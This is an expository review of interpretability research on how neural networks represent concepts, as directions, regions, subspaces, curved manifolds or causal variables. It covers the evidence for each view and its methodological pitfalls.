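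They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a seven-billion-parameter language model. For 26 of them, the word pairs were much better aligned than random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the gender direction did not. When they added the steering vector for gender to the context "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

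The theory covers only the last layer, where the model compares context vectors with word vectors, and it applies only to concepts that can be expressed by pairs of single words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs and that one pair can fit several concepts. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal.

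*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles reported in both papers by Park and colleagues appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the angles are weak evidence. The steering results are stronger evidence, because a random vector would not be expected to change "king" to "queen".

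*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers often treat probes and steering vectors as the same kind of object because computers store both as lists of numbers. If a neuron's values are made ten times larger, the matching entry of a steering vector must grow tenfold and the matching weight of a probe must shrink tenfold. The two are interchangeable only after someone has chosen how to measure lengths and angles. TCAV depends on such a choice because it trains a probe and then uses the probe's weights as a step through activation space.

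### How far linearity holds

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all concepts as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some concepts this way. Counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle, refute the strong version. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because any concept that isn't represented as a direction can be counted as an exception. The survey recommends testing one concept at a time, in a stated model, layer and dataset.

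A linear probe's accuracy can depend heavily on the choice of concept. In an example from the survey, researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%, because the network had encoded the board from the point of view of the player to move. Relations also differ in how well a linear map captures them. A linear map recovers a country's capital from the country's activation vector, but linear maps do poorly for companies and their chief executives, who appear together less often in the training data.

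Theory and experiment also point to different layers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why directions would form in the last layer, based on how models learn to predict the next word. Yet in most experiments, probing and steering work best in the middle layers, and Lee, Canby and colleagues list this as an open problem.

Word order also poses a problem, because a model that represents a sentence by adding up one vector per concept gets the same sum for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that several language models behave as if they combine each word with its role, such as subject or object, before adding. Editing a model's activations could make it treat "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as if the lawyer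 were the clever one. A linear procedure can still recover which word fills which role, so this is a problem for assigning each word one fixed direction more than for linearity itself.

The meaning of a direction can also change with context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on activations from the language model Gemma 3 to tell factual answers from false ones. When a conversation declared it "opposite day" and gave a few examples, the false answers moved to the factual side. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data to get a more robust direction. The new direction still worked for general science questions, but during a replayed conversation about the model's own consciousness, it reversed for questions on that topic. The model may have changed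 what it represents as factual, or the direction may have tracked something else all along, such as which answers suit the role the model is playing. Either way, a classifier that works at the start of a conversation can be systematically wrong later.

### Detecting, steering and being a concept

Researchers make three claims about directions: that a direction detects a concept, that moving activations along it changes the network's behaviour, and that the concept is the direction. Evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

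*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, distinguishes weak decodability, where a probe works on new data of the same kind, from strong decodability, where it still works after someone deliberately changes the inputs. In the two-neuron example, the direction (0.8, 0.6) with a threshold of 3.4 perfectly separates the outdoor striped photographs from the others. But the indoor striped photograph at (3,1) gets only 3.0, and the plain photograph at (1,3) gets 3.8 when moved outdoors to (1,5). Both fall on the wrong side of the threshold, so the direction is only weakly decodable.

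A direction that detects a concept well may have little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into many learned directions, then ranked these once by alignment with the probe and once by effect on the output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off directions that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for directions that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones.

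A direction that influences a model's output doesn't necessarily let us control that output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that erasing a direction from a language model that answered medical questions lowered its performance by 3.6 percentage points, so the model was using something in that direction. Steering along a fixed direction still didn't correct the model's mistakes.

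Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that made language models perform a task with over 90% accuracy, even though translating the vectors into words with the model's own output layer produced nothing coherent. This is a narrow test of decoding, and a trained probe might have found more. The vectors may work like instructions to carry out a task, in which case they need not resemble the task's answers.

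Sometimes the same direction can be used both to detect a concept and to steer the model. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most influence on later layers. Their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and they steered the model much better. An ordinary probe apparently gets its last few points of accuracy from directions that have little effect on later layers.

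A stronger claim is that the concept *is* the direction, but most of the work above doesn't need it. For Kim and colleagues, a set of examples defines the concept and the CAV represents it. For Park and colleagues, the concept is the factor that varies. Equating the concept with the direction helps when labels don't distinguish two concepts. If a network was trained only on red triangles, "red" and "triangle" may share a direction and would then count as one concept, which could well be the right description of that network.

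But if a concept is a direction, then "striped" is a different concept at every layer, and two networks with different numbers of neurons cannot share any concept, because they have no directions in common. Grouping directions from different layers and networks as versions of the same concept requires some other standard for deciding which ones belong, such as a set of photographs that people have labelled as striped.

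## A concept as a subspace, region or curved surface

A layer can separate a concept perfectly without having a direction for it. Suppose a layer with two neurons responds to photographs of four animals like this:

| Animal | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Product | Striped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| zebra | −1 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| lion | 1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| cow | −1 | 1 | −1 | no |

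The striped animals and the others both average (0, 0), so the difference of averages is zero and gives no direction. A linear classifier with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and threshold *t* also fails. To put the tiger and the zebra above the threshold, it needs *w*₁ + *w*₂ > *t* and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ > *t*, which add up to 0 > 2*t*. To put the lion and the cow below it, it needs *w*₁ − *w*₂ < *t* and −*w*₁ + *w*₂ < *t*, which add up to 0 < 2*t*, so *t* would have to be both negative and positive. But the rule "the product of the two coordinates is above zero" sorts all four animals correctly.

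Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) use the same four animals in *Concept Activation Regions* and point out that a network with this layout can still classify every photograph correctly. Its last layer only needs flat boundaries between classes, and a straight line can separate any corner of a square from the other three. Training does not require all striped animals to be on the same side of a line.

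### Regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region of activation space. They assume that the space divides into a region where examples mostly have the concept and another where they mostly lack it. They also assume that two nearby points in a crowded part of the space belong to the same region. A region can consist of separate pieces, such as one around the tigers and one around the zebras.

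Finding the region requires a measure of closeness, called a kernel. A common one is κ(*a*, *b*) = exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²), which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. The concept density at a point *h* compares its closeness to the positive and the negative examples:

ρ(*h*) = average of κ(*h*, *p*) over positive examples *p* − average of κ(*h*, *n*) over negative examples *n*

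A new photograph at (0.8, 0.9) has a closeness of 0.95 to the tiger and less than 0.04 to each of the other animals. Its density is about 0.44, which is positive, so the photograph counts as striped. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a support vector classifier, which draws a similar boundary but stores only some of the examples.

They compared this classifier with a linear one on networks that recognise handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and bird species. Each classifier learned a concept from 200 positive and 200 negative examples, then sorted 100 new ones. The region classifier was substantially more accurate, especially in the last layers. These have fewer neurons, which leaves a linear classifier less room to separate the examples with a flat boundary. But linear classifiers are sometimes enough. In a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, they recognised the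 five grades doctors use with 90–100% accuracy.

For each class, the TCAR score is the share of its examples that fall inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of each class that has the concept according to human annotations. The correlations were 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. This test favours TCAR because TCAR measures how often a concept occurs in a class, while TCAV measures whether the class score responds to it. A network that didn't use stripes to classify zebras could still get a TCAR score of 1 for stripes in zebras if its activations happened to separate striped animals from the rest.

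### Subspaces

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin. It specifies which combinations of neurons carry a concept but not the boundary at which the concept begins. For the four animals, the subspace for "striped" is the whole plane, because the rule depends on both neurons.

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) divides a layer's activation space into orthogonal subspaces, one for each concept. If the columns of a matrix *U*ₖ are the directions that span subspace *k*, then *U*ₖᵀ*a* gives the part of the activation vector *a* that lies in that subspace. The parts add up to *a*, so inserting this step into a trained network doesn't change its output.

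Earlier methods found subspaces by clustering activations, but Chormai and colleagues note that such methods can pick out patterns that hardly affect the output. They look for subspaces with high relevance instead:

*R*ₖ = (*U*ₖᵀ*a*) · (*U*ₖᵀ*c*)

The context vector *c* describes how the output responds to each neuron. If the activations are *a* = (2, 1, 5) and *c* = (1, 2, 0), the plane of the first two neurons has a relevance of 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The third neuron has a relevance of 5 × 0 = 0, although it is the most active.

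Splitting an image classifier's evidence for "basketball" into four subspaces produced heat maps that highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball in one photograph. People named these concepts by looking at the heat maps, so the concepts are model-native ones that happened to be easy to name. Because the subspaces are at right angles to each other, a layer can't have more of them than it has neurons.

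### Polytopes

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) analyses networks using polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, such as polygons and pyramids. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its weighted input exceeds a threshold, so each neuron divides the space of its inputs along a flat boundary. Together, these boundaries divide the space into polytopes. Within one polytope, the same neurons are on, and the network applies the same linear transformation plus a constant. A polytope's code lists which neurons are on (1) and which are off (0).

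Suppose the four animals' activations pass to two such neurons, each of which copies one input and has a threshold of zero. The codes are then 11 for the tiger, 00 for the zebra, 10 for the lion and 01 for the cow. Black and colleagues suggest that the basic unit of meaning is a group of nearby polytopes, which have similar codes, so the network processes the inputs in them similarly. By this standard, the tiger and zebra belong to two units, because their codes differ in both places. Crabbé and van der Schaar would count the striped animals as one concept whose region has two pieces.

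One reason to look beyond directions is that a vector's length can matter as well. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, although the vector's direction hadn't changed. They expected the predicted class to change where there were many boundaries between polytopes, the regions of activation space within which the network computes a single affine function, but many changes happened where there were few. As they predicted, boundaries in a trained image classifier were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew towards the output. They also found directions in GPT-2 that mostly had a single meaning, and they are not sure that polytopes are worth the extra complexity.

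Park, Choe and colleagues, in *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, instead represent categories as polytopes. The vectors for a category's members are the corners, and the polytope contains every weighted average of them. If the only kinds of animal were mammals, birds, fish and reptiles, "animal" would be a pyramid with four corners. They prove that the members form a shape of this kind, called a simplex, if for every possible set of probabilities there is a context that gives the members those probabilities. In their theory, the step from a category to a subcategory, such as from "animal" to "bird", is perpendicular to the vector for the broader category. They report that the theory holds in the language model Gemma for 957 concepts from WordNet, a hierarchical database of English words.

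*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes the same objection to these polytopes as to the right angles. Four random points in a high-dimensional space will almost certainly form a pyramid, so finding one is no evidence that four words belong to a category. The right angles may also have a simpler source, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes the hierarchical pattern to which words appear together in text.

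### Days of the week on a circle

Days of the week repeat, so they don't fit on a line, where Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models arrange them in a circle. If Monday is day 0, an ideal circle puts day *d* at

(cos(2π*d*/7), sin(2π*d*/7))

and adding *k* days means rotating by *k* sevenths of a full turn. Monday is at (1, 0), and two days later is (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. One more step from Sunday leads back to Monday.

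Any two unrelated concepts also take up two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for whether a circle is a single unit. It must not split into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or parts that are never active together, like different breeds of dog. They grouped similar directions from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster on both criteria. The clusters for days, months and years, which form circles, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

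They also tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is". The researchers then moved the model's activation for the day to another day's point on the circle, and replaced everything else in that layer's activation vector with an average. In early layers, this shifted the model's preference towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector did, so the circle carries information about which day the question mentions. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the questions correctly.

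This doesn't show that a model adds days by rotating. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition. For "six months after August", it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It combines the two numbers at layer 18, but the circle for the answer appears only at layers 22–25. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model output the predicted total, or that total plus 100, more than 60% of the time. It never output a month. The model represents the total on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers rather than months. The study covers only this model, so others may do it differently.

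Researchers also disagree about whether the points between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as expected if the circle represented continuous time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) fitted a smooth curve through the seven days at a late layer. Moving the activation along this curve shifted the model's answer smoothly from one day to the next, while moving it in a straight line made the answer jump between days that aren't neighbours.

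Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the experiment at layer 2 and found that the output changed in steps instead, barely changing near each day and changing quickly in between. Times of day moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, and phrases like "very rainy" had effects of similar size, while neighbouring days were 44–60° apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours.

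These results suggest that the model has seven separate states for the weekdays, in a meaningful order, and that the curve between them comes from the researchers' fitting method. The results could differ for colours and other continuous concepts, because weekdays are themselves separate.

### Counting characters along a curve

Researchers call a smooth curve or surface in activation space a manifold. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found one in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku when it continues text with a fixed line width. To break lines at the right point, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

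A linear probe predicted this number with an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. When the researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. A probe can do well on such a curve, just as you can work out how far up a spiral staircase someone is from their height, so its accuracy doesn't prove that the model has a direction for line length.

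Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a curve is useful. On a straight line, 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or require very long vectors. A curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct with vectors of similar length. It also lets the model compare two numbers by rotation. One part of the model rotates the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The dot product of the two is then largest when the line is almost full. With a single dimension, the model could only multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the line.

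Erasing the six-dimensional subspace mainly harmed predictions where a new line should start. The researchers also tested a 42-character line with a limit of about 50, where the next word, "aluminum", no longer fitted. Replacing the activation's position in the subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line. These experiments show that the subspace matters and that the averages work as substitutes for real activations. They don't test the parts of the curve between whole numbers, which don't correspond to any character count.

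Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose a more general shape for DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. They started with 32,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder but found that these clustered more than the theory of nearly perpendicular directions predicts. On their alternative account, an activation vector is a sum of several weighted averages:

*a* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ, where the weights *w*ᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1 for each *i*

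Each *i* is a group, such as animals, colours or textures, and each *z*ᵢⱼ is a typical example within it, called an archetype. A patch of a photograph might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. A concept is then a bounded region around an archetype, so a patch can't become more rabbit-like without limit, as it could if "rabbit" were a direction.

Fel and colleagues base this partly on the model's design. Its attention heads, which combine information from different patches, each output a weighted average of vectors, and the model adds these averages together. But the vectors that a head averages change from image to image, so the design alone doesn't guarantee a fixed set of archetypes.

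### Shapes that fit any labels

The main objection to richer shapes is that a flexible enough shape can fit any labels, including meaningless ones. There are 16 ways to label the four animals "yes" or "no". A straight line can separate the "yes" animals from the "no" animals in 14 of these, and a kernel classifier can do so in all 16, so its success with "striped" proves nothing on its own. Directions have a similar problem in large layers, since a linear probe can fit almost any labels if there are more neurons than examples.

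Testing on new examples guards against this, because a boundary fitted to random labels would do no better than chance on them. Crabbé and van der Schaar measured accuracy on new examples and ran a permutation test, which checks whether real labels give better results than shuffled ones. Their classifiers passed, except for some concepts at two layers of the bird network.

But a shape can pass both checks without representing the concept. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 for cats and −1 for hoofed animals, and neuron 2 is −1 for photographs taken on the savanna and 1 for all others. If the lions and zebras are on the savanna and the tigers and cows are not, the activations match those in the table. The product rule will then pick out the striped animals in new photographs of the same kind, although neither neuron responds to stripes.

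The bird results may have this weakness, because Crabbé and van der Schaar used the same species-wide labels as Koh and colleagues. A region for "black wings" could simply be a collection of species. One could check by inventing attributes, assigning them to whole species at random and training region classifiers on them. If these classifiers were as accurate as the one for black wings, its accuracy would be little evidence that the region represents wings.

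Interventions are a stricter test, but they are harder to carry out for a region than for a direction, because no single step adds the concept everywhere. Adding (0, 2) to the lion's activations gives (1, 1), which is inside the region for "striped", but adding it to the cow's gives (−1, 3), which is outside. If neuron 2 responds to the savanna, the step changes how the network represents the lion's background, not its coat. Painting stripes on the lion in the photograph would be more informative. If the activations stay at (1, −1), the region depends on the kind of animal and the background, even if it sorts the original photographs well.

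## A concept as a causal variable

On the causal view, a network has the concept "striped" only if changing the stripes changes what the network does. This rules out information that a probe can find but the network never uses. It can also separate concepts that apply to the same things, such as having a heart and having a kidney, because someone can remove one organ and leave the other.

A researcher can change the stripes by editing the photograph, which treats them as a variable in the world that produced the input, or by editing the network's activations, which treats them as a variable inside the network.

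### Changing the picture

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, treat a photograph as the product of many concepts, such as its objects, background and lighting. They define a concept's effect on a classifier's output *f* as a difference between two averages:

CaCE = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *I* is the image, and *C* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The "do" means setting *C* to that value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and leaving the other concepts alone. Without the "do", the formula gives the observed difference between images with the concept and images without it.

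Suppose a classifier gives the class "cow" a score of 2 if a photograph contains grass and 0 if it doesn't. Grass appears in 90% of photographs with cows and 10% of those without. The average score is therefore 1.8 with cows and 0.2 without, so the observed difference for "cow" is 1.6. But adding or removing a cow doesn't change the score if the grass stays the same, so the causal effect of "cow" is 0. The causal effect of "grass" is 2. The classifier does well on ordinary photographs but gives a score of 0 to a cow on a beach with no grass.

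Goyal and colleagues found a similar gap in a network that sorts pictures of single bars into horizontal and vertical. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. Changing a bar's colour didn't change the network's prediction, so the causal effect of colour was 0, yet colour got a TCAV score of 1.0. TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so this score doesn't imply a large effect, but most readers would take it to mean that colour matters. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the network relied partly on colour, and the causal effect rose to 0.58.

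Real photographs are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce images from labels and used it to generate the same image with and without the concept. To test the method, they pasted an object into 99% of a set of bathroom photographs and 1% of a set of shower photographs, which let them measure the true effect directly. The true effect was 0.69, while the observed difference between photographs with and without the object was 0.84. Generating both images from scratch gave an estimate of 0.65, but recreating an existing photograph and changing only the concept gave 0.35. A generative model can also learn the correlations it is meant to remove, for example by adding a car when asked for a bicycle.

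The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption may fail for concepts that exclude each other. It also fails for the equal sides and equal angles of a triangle, because a triangle can't have one without the other.

### What else changes with the concept

Sometimes a change to one concept should change others. If photographers go to pastures because they want pictures of cows, then cows cause grass to appear in photographs. Setting "cow" to 1 would raise the share of photographs with grass from 10% to 90%, and the causal effect of "cow" would be 1.6 instead of 0.

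In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) explicitly treat concepts as causal variables. Their framework combines the network with a mapping from concepts to inputs and a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. They score a concept by its probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding the concept would produce the output, given that both are absent.

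The probability of sufficiency is 1 for "grass" and a high cow score. For "cow", the photographs don't fully determine it, even if cows do cause grass. Suppose that, of 100 scenes, 10 would have grass without a cow and 90 would have grass with one. If the 10 scenes that would be bare with a cow are all among the 90 that would be bare without one, adding a cow brings grass to 80 of those 90. If none of them are, it brings grass to all 90. The probability of sufficiency is therefore between 89% and 100%. Bjøru and colleagues allow for such ranges when the causal model is only partly known.

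They also stress that people must interpret an explanation under the assumptions that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether the classifier would recognise a cow on a beach should hold the grass fixed, which gives an effect of 0. The figure of 1.6 instead measures how the scores would change if photographers set out to photograph more cows.

### Swapping activations

A variable can also affect the output in every case but have an average effect of 0. Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. Making the first pair match changes the answer from "no" to "yes" if the second pair matches, and from "yes" to "no" if it doesn't. If half of the second pairs match, these effects cancel out on average.

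Causal abstraction compares individual cases instead, and it looks for the variable inside the network. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*:

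1. Write down an algorithm the network might follow. For example, it might first compute *S* = *x* + *y* and then *S* + *z*.
2. Choose a place in the network that might carry *S*.
3. Run the network on one input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activations at that place.
4. Run it on another input, such as (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the activations there with the recorded ones.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. With *S* = 4 + 5 = 9 and *z* = 3, the algorithm gives 12.

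The swap is called an interchange intervention. If the place carried only *x*, the network would output 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it carried the total of all three numbers, the network would output 15. If the outputs match the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, the place plays the role of *S*.

The paper also constructs a network in which a probe succeeds but the swap fails. One layer has three neurons, which hold *x* + *y*, *x* + *y* + *z*, and *z*, and the output copies the second. A probe reads *x* + *y* perfectly from the first neuron. But for the input (1, 2, 3), changing that neuron's value from 3 to 9 leaves the output at 6.

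Geiger and colleagues then tested BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They ran interchange interventions on a million ordered pairs of examples. Probes could decode the logical relation between the sentences' object noun phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea", at almost every location they tested, but the interventions worked at only a few. Even at those locations, the interventions worked for only some of the examples, so the algorithm describes the model's behaviour on that subset.

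### Finding the subspace

The 2021 method matches each variable with its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can miss a variable. Their example is a network that computes "*p* and *q*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its only hidden layer rotates the point (*p*, *q*) by 20°, and the output is "true" if the values of the layer's two neurons add up to more than 1.8.

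The input (0, 1) gives activations of (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). To test whether the first neuron carries *p*, we can replace its activation in the run on (0, 1) with 0.60. The activations then sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false", but the algorithm outputs "true" because both *p* and *q* are now true. Rotating the original activations back by 20° gives coordinates equal to *p* and *q*. If we replace the first of these coordinates with its value from (1, 1) and undo the rotation, we get (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The layer therefore carries *p* along a direction that involves both neurons.

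Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. If *b* and *s* are the activation vectors for the two inputs, the new activation vector is

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹[*PRs* + (1 − *P*)*Rb*]

*R* is the rotation, and *P* keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts *R* to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network stays fixed. The share of swaps after which the outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy. In the original method, researchers choose by hand how many coordinates to assign to the variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn this number as well.

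On the task with two pairs of objects, the rotations that Geiger and colleagues trained reached 100% accuracy in the first layer for an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results, while the best groups of neurons they found by brute-force search reached 60%. In BERT, they also reached 100% for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". These accuracies are for the examples used to train the rotations.

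A second search split BERT's subspace for entailment into two parts that carried the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 98%. Swapping the subspace had therefore swapped the words, and the model could still compute their relation later. The same search failed to split the subspace for whether the first pair matched, and accuracy stayed at about 51%. A successful swap therefore shows that a subspace contains enough information to determine a variable, but not that the network has already computed it.

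### Matching a person's concepts

A variable can have a causal role in a network without matching anything a person would call "size" or "temperature". Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describe a way to decide when a human name fits. Imagine a person with a knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the network's variables. If turning the "size" knob moves one variable in a way the person can follow, they can call that variable "size". The network's variables are aligned with the person's concepts if they meet two conditions:

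- Each variable responds to only one knob and doesn't move when the person turns the others.
- As its knob turns up, the variable either always rises or always falls, on average.

The first condition, disentanglement, isn't enough by itself. A variable that responds only to size could still be 3 for small objects, 1 for medium ones and 2 for large ones, and a person would have trouble recognising it as size. What counts as a concept also depends on the person, since a doctor may have a concept of "intraepithelial" that a patient lacks.

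Training on labels doesn't guarantee alignment. Marconato and colleagues describe networks that learn the shape and size of an object from fully labelled pictures in which it is always in the centre. When the object appears near a corner instead, the variables for shape and size can reveal which corner it is near, which means that information about position has leaked into them.

The knob test also works in only one direction, because the person changes the world and watches the network. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so turning the temperature knob should change the network's variables for both temperature and colour. But the network may compute each variable separately from the photograph, in which case changing its temperature variable directly would leave its colour variable unchanged. Causal abstraction would then fail even though the variables are correctly named, because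 it also requires interventions inside the network to have the effects that the person expects.

Intervening on a variable requires control over the world. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) ask when data alone can determine a concept. They assume that every input comes from a hidden vector *z*, and they define a concept as a linear map *A*. An input has the concept to degree *b* if *Az* = *b*. The data consist of a general collection of inputs and several filtered collections, such as one of dark red objects. The concepts are identifiable if every model of this kind that fits the data gives the same values for them, apart from shifts, rescaling and reordering.

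If red objects are usually large, filtering for red also raises the share of large objects. But Rajendran and colleagues assume that the filter depends only on redness and random noise. Among equally red objects, the share of large ones is then the same in the filtered collection as in the general one, which helps to tell redness from size without any intervention. They prove that *n* + 2 collections are enough to identify *n* one-dimensional concepts, while most earlier guarantees needed as many collections as *z* has dimensions. The assumption fails if the person who gathers red objects also prefers large ones. Even when the data determine a concept, a particular network may not use it.

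### Explanations with several concepts

Testing one concept at a time can miss concepts that substitute for each other. Suppose a network answers "cow" whenever it detects grass or a fence. In a photograph with both, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore look for sets of concepts:

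- An *abductive explanation* is a set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased. In the example, "grass" is one and "fence" is another.
- A *contrastive explanation* is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. In the example, it is "grass" and "fence" together.

Both kinds must be minimal, meaning that no concept can be dropped from the set. In the experiments, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction for some photographs of ships, and "forest" for some photographs of deer. These results suggest that the backgrounds provided much of the evidence for those predictions.

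Checking every combination of concepts quickly becomes impractical, since 20 concepts have over a million combinations. Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the network's prediction away from the original one, and they report evidence that supports this. Under this assumption, checking a set takes only one run of the later part of the network.

Some methods test whether a concept affects a network's prediction by erasing it from the activations. To locate the concept, they assume it is a direction, which they derive from captions using CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. Erasing "harbour" should ideally leave "water" unchanged, but in practice erasing one concept can alter others. A change in the prediction may then be due to a concept other than the one being tested.

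### Maps that fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search makes a similar assumption. It uses a rotation, which can isolate a variable only if the variable occupies a linear subspace. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), for instance, describes the search using a learnable invertible function instead of a rotation.

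In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that this freedom can make the test meaningless. They prove that if the function can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. The network also needs enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps.

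For example, suppose the adding network actually computes *y* + *z* first. A complicated enough function can work out the whole input from the activations, calculate *x* + *y* and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap puts 9 there, the inverse function only has to return some activation vector that makes the rest of the network output 12. All the swaps succeed, but the function does the calculation that the test attributes to the network.

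In experiments, the function can reach high accuracy even on a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm's variable records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible function, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for models with random weights. On the task with two pairs of objects, it was over 80% for a random network.

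Geiger and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this problem with rotations. Searching for a rotation couldn't raise accuracy above chance in small random networks, but it could when the layer was many times larger than the input.

One safeguard is to test the function on new kinds of examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the functions had memorised the names. The functions still worked on new sentences with names from training, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem.

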